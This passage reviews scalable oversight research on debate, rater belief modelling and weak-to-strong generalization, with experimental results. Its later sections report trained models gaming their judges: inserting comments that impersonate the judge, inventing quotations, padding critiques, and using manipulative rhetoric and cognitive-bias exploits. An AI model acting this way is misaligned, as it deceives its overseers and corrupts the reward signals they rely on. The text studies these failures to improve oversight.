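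This protection can also make true statements lose, because Bob can replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving shows that if both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument that survives errors on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice has 15 arguments that share no questions, Bob can break at most ten of them, and Alice wins with one of the others. If all 15 depend on one question, Bob overwrites that answer and Alice loses, even if the statement is true. The rule therefore reduces errors in Alice's favor but adds errors against her, and it adds the fewest when the evidence is least correlated.

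The result is less certain for debaters with limited computing power. Bob could then correct only sets of errors that have a reasonably compact description. Irving suspects that something useful still holds but is not confident.

### Which questions does the limit apply to?

A fraction of questions means little without a specified distribution $\mu$ over them. Irving considers both the questions people normally receive and those trained debaters end up asking, which could be very different.

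A low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make an ordinary debate safe. Suppose people get ten of the same 10,000 questions wrong, and trained debaters steer 90% of their debates to those ten. People are still right on 99.9% of the questions, but they give a wrong answer in 90% of debates.

If Bob's 0.1% allowance applies to all 10,000 questions, Bob can overwrite the ten bad answers and stop the false claims. But Bob could also overwrite those ten answers if they were correct, so no debate that ended on one of those questions could establish anything. If the allowance applies only to the questions that debaters actually ask, it is far too small to offset a 90% error rate.

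Developers can always find out which questions trained debaters ask by watching them, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. For either set of questions, they still have to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them.

Bob's classifier also can't be written down in practice, because it needs a verdict on every possible question. Irving avoids this problem with *cross-examination*, a technique described in *Writeup*, 2019 OpenAI research by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. After the debaters receive the top-level question, the developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject a particular human answer, and the developer resets Cliff after each query so that one query can't influence the next. The developer draws random questions from $\mu$ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many of the human answers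 to them. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can overwrite a human answer only if Cliff rejects it.

Cliff is easy to check. With 10,000 random questions, a developer could reliably tell a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate without knowing the right answer to any of them. Building Cliff is harder, because it has to cover the whole debate before the debate starts. Irving considers building it gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches can ask the same question, and it is unclear how to divide the allowance between them.

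### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asks how anyone would choose $\varepsilon$. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the most important questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with.

Irving replies that a developer could give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often their answers differ from the usual ones. This requires knowing $\mu$, which Irving admits is hard. Like any expert audit, it also misses mistakes that the experts share, so the developer could set $\varepsilon$ too low and let some false claims win.

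Irving also suggests raising $\varepsilon$ until debate stops making progress on useful problems, then lowering it a little. He says this "isn't amazing" but expects that developers will have to set many safety parameters this way. It would show developers how much protection they can have while debate remains useful, which may be more or less than the judges' errors require.

Wei Dai also doubts that many true statements have arguments robust enough to win. In Dai's analogy, the human is replaced by a perfect oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Alice claims that a particular program never stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant ones. Unless Alice can prove the claim without the oracle, Alice loses despite being right. Irving's reply doesn't address this analogy. The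 analogy matters less if people can approach real questions from many independent directions.

### Crediting a rating to what the rater believed

A developer could try to model what people believe and use that to reinterpret their ratings, instead of protecting a procedure against errors. Lang and Forré start from the observation that raters score what they think happened. Raters who gave positive feedback to the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball were wrong about what it did, but their feedback still accurately reflected how much they valued grasping.

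Suppose that a rater cares about two features, whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it came near the ball, and watches two videos:

| Video | What happened (grasped, near) | What the rater believed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 11 |
| Hand beside the ball | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

A developer who credits the scores to what happened sees the same behavior twice, with scores of 11 and 1, and might value it at their average of 6. The developer also learns nothing about grasping, because no video shows a grasp. Crediting the scores to the rater's beliefs gives

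$$r_{\text{grasp}} + r_{\text{near}} = 11, \qquad r_{\text{near}} = 1 ,$$

so a grasp is worth 10 and being near the ball is worth 1. The hand that only seemed to grasp the ball deserves a score of 1, and a real grasp deserves 11. The developer has worked out the value of a grasp from a video that doesn't contain one.

With only the first video, any pair of values that adds up to 11 would fit, including 1 for grasping and 10 for being near, which would make hovering almost as good as grasping. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the table of believed features and $\Lambda$ the table of true features of every possible behavior. A change $v$ in the values leaves all the ratings unchanged if $\mathcal{E}v = 0$. The remaining ambiguity is the set of all $\Lambda v$ for such changes, which are their possible effects on the true worth of behaviors. When that set contains only zero, the developer can recover the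 worth of every behavior exactly. This is guaranteed if the true features of each behavior are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believed they saw.

Prior knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity. If the developer already knew that the rater valued a grasp ten times as much as being near, the first video would be enough.

Raters can be wrong about individual samples without preventing their preferences from being inferred, but they have to notice every relevant feature in at least one sample. Lang and Forré give the example of a reviewer who misses a security flaw in a piece of code. If the reviewer never believes that any sample contains such a flaw, the ratings fit someone who likes security flaws just as well as someone who hates them. Adding one sample in which the reviewer does notice a flaw shows which is true, even though the reviewer still misses the first one.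 Collecting more ratings of flaws that nobody notices would not help.

A developer won't know exactly which features a person has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore introduce *covering*. One belief model covers another if, for any values the person could have, it can reproduce both the true worth of every behavior and the scores the person would give. Suppose the developer's model treats "in front of the ball" and "beside the ball" as separate features, while the rater cares only about nearness. The developer's model covers the rater's because it can give both positions the same value. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values that fit the ratings also give the correct worth of every behavior.

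However, a covering model can leave more ambiguity. If the rater believed the hand was in front of the ball for both ratings, the developer would know nothing about the value of the hand being beside it. The developer would need another rating or a reason to give the two positions equal value. In a larger example with a hand and a button on a small grid, Lang and Forré show that requiring mirror-image scenes to have equal value removes all the ambiguity, and that some remains without this requirement.

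They suggest that the internal features of a large AI model might be rich enough to cover a person's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. The developer would still have to predict what raters believe about each output, including their mistaken beliefs. Irving's rule avoids that requirement but needs a limit on the number of mistakes. (The earlier analysis of raters who see only part of an agent's work, by Lang, Foote and colleagues, is a special case of this framework.)

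### Learning from a weaker supervisor

When people can't judge the work that matters, Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives to training directly on human approval. One is scalable oversight, which is meant to improve people's judgments. The other is to train a model on tasks people can supervise and rely on it to generalize to harder ones, but developers can't check the result directly.

In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a related idea, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like RLHF.

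A student model can outperform its supervisor because it learns which label the supervisor is most likely to give to each kind of question. Suppose that the supervisor labels 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that 20% of the questions contain a double negative. Suppose also that the student can learn both the truth and the supervisor's habits, has plenty of examples, and always gives the most likely label.

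| How the supervisor errs | Student's accuracy with a double negative | Student's accuracy on the rest | Student's accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 20% of all questions, at random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| On 60% with a double negative and 10% of the rest | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| On every question with a double negative | 0% | 100% | 80% |

In the first row, the right label is the most common one for every kind of question, so the student doesn't learn the scattered errors. In the second row, the student is no more accurate overall than its supervisor, and it is worse on double negatives, where its error rate is 100% and the supervisor's is 60%. The supervisor's accuracy is 80% in every row, so what the student will learn can't be predicted from that figure alone.

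Real students are less extreme, because they may not pick up the pattern or may already know enough of the truth to resist it. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones. But they warned that this might not last, because models trained on human writing could become very good at predicting human mistakes. In another comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley complains that researchers working on this method acknowledge that supervisors make mistakes but hardly study the structure of those mistakes.

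In a more recent experiment, a model became more accurate than its supervisor and then exploited it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Flash Lite, judged the solutions, and its verdicts were the only reward for correctness. Flash Lite could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The model it supervised peaked at 72.6%, closing 56% of the gap between Flash Lite and a model trained on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%. The supervised model's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising.

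By then the model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The model was producing new kinds of output on which the judge would err, which goes beyond copying a supervisor's labels. A supervisor whose errors are harmless in a fixed set of labels may therefore still be unsafe as a source of reward.

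### Debates designed to exploit the judge

Only one of the recent experiments with people was designed to trigger systematic errors in a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and choose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a known bias by fixing the reader's attention on an early piece of information, making fallacious arguments, using jargon or arguing at greater length. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

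The techniques shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had swung at least one of six AI judges and had backfired with none.

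This error averages out in the experiment but might not in training. If judges would normally pick the culprit 60% of the time, a shift of 8.6 points raises that to about 69% when the honest side uses the technique and lowers it to about 51% when the dishonest side does. The average is still 60%. If dishonest debaters need rhetoric more and learn to use it more, accuracy moves toward 51%. If both sides learn it equally well, the effects might cancel, but the experiment didn't include debates in which both sides used a technique.

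Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias toward the first speaker, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The two stories in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

People who correctly identified the side using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the manipulation may have protected them, but they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. Every participant read a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the same rhetoric would have done more harm without an opponent.

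### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate corrects beliefs that judges already hold. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start from a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft.

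| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who later discussed the debate in groups | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, who began well below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing again would be expected to bring them up to about 50%, and 57.6% is not reliably above that. People who heard from a single AI advocate went from 51.3% to 48.8%, finishing fewer than nine points behind the debate group, a gap that could be due to chance. The second row is more convincing because that group started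 near 50%, although its improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The last two rows come closest to a test of systematic error in AI judges. Debate slightly strengthened Claude's false beliefs but corrected some of Gemini's. However, the researchers had told these models to respond from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. The results may therefore reflect how each model balanced its instructions more than how debate affects a sincere mistake.

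Some theoretical work suggests that diverse juries would make judges harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues found that increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not reliably improve its accuracy. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did raise the accuracy of diverse panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

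*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on debates over claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many people already have strong views. After a debate, AI judges assigned to imitate particular kinds of people, including their beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

The judge's ability matters too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on simpler methods only when the judge's capability exceeded a certain level. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the gap grew.

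### Training the debaters

Debaters that haven't been trained to win may never discover a judge's weaknesses, so training is a harder test. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, some versions of the model also learned to act as a critic, which argued that each solution was wrong and earned reward whenever the judge agreed. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without a critic, and stayed near that level as training went on. Avoiding the later decline seen without a critic matters more than the two points, because a developer without ground truth wouldn't know when to stop training.

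The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. The judge was therefore rejecting correct solutions, which is an unfavorable error. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem, but it leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues could choose that remedy only because they had located the bias.

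The judge was easier to fool when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped the judge stay accurate, but the replies also became more manipulative, with capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

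Critics may use such tricks because persuading a judge of the truth is hard. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognize correct solutions.

None of these experiments let a debater overwrite the judge's answers, so they don't test Irving's rule. Mathematics would be a good place to test it because researchers can count a judge's errors there. They could then let the critic overwrite that many of the judge's answers and measure how many correct solutions still win.
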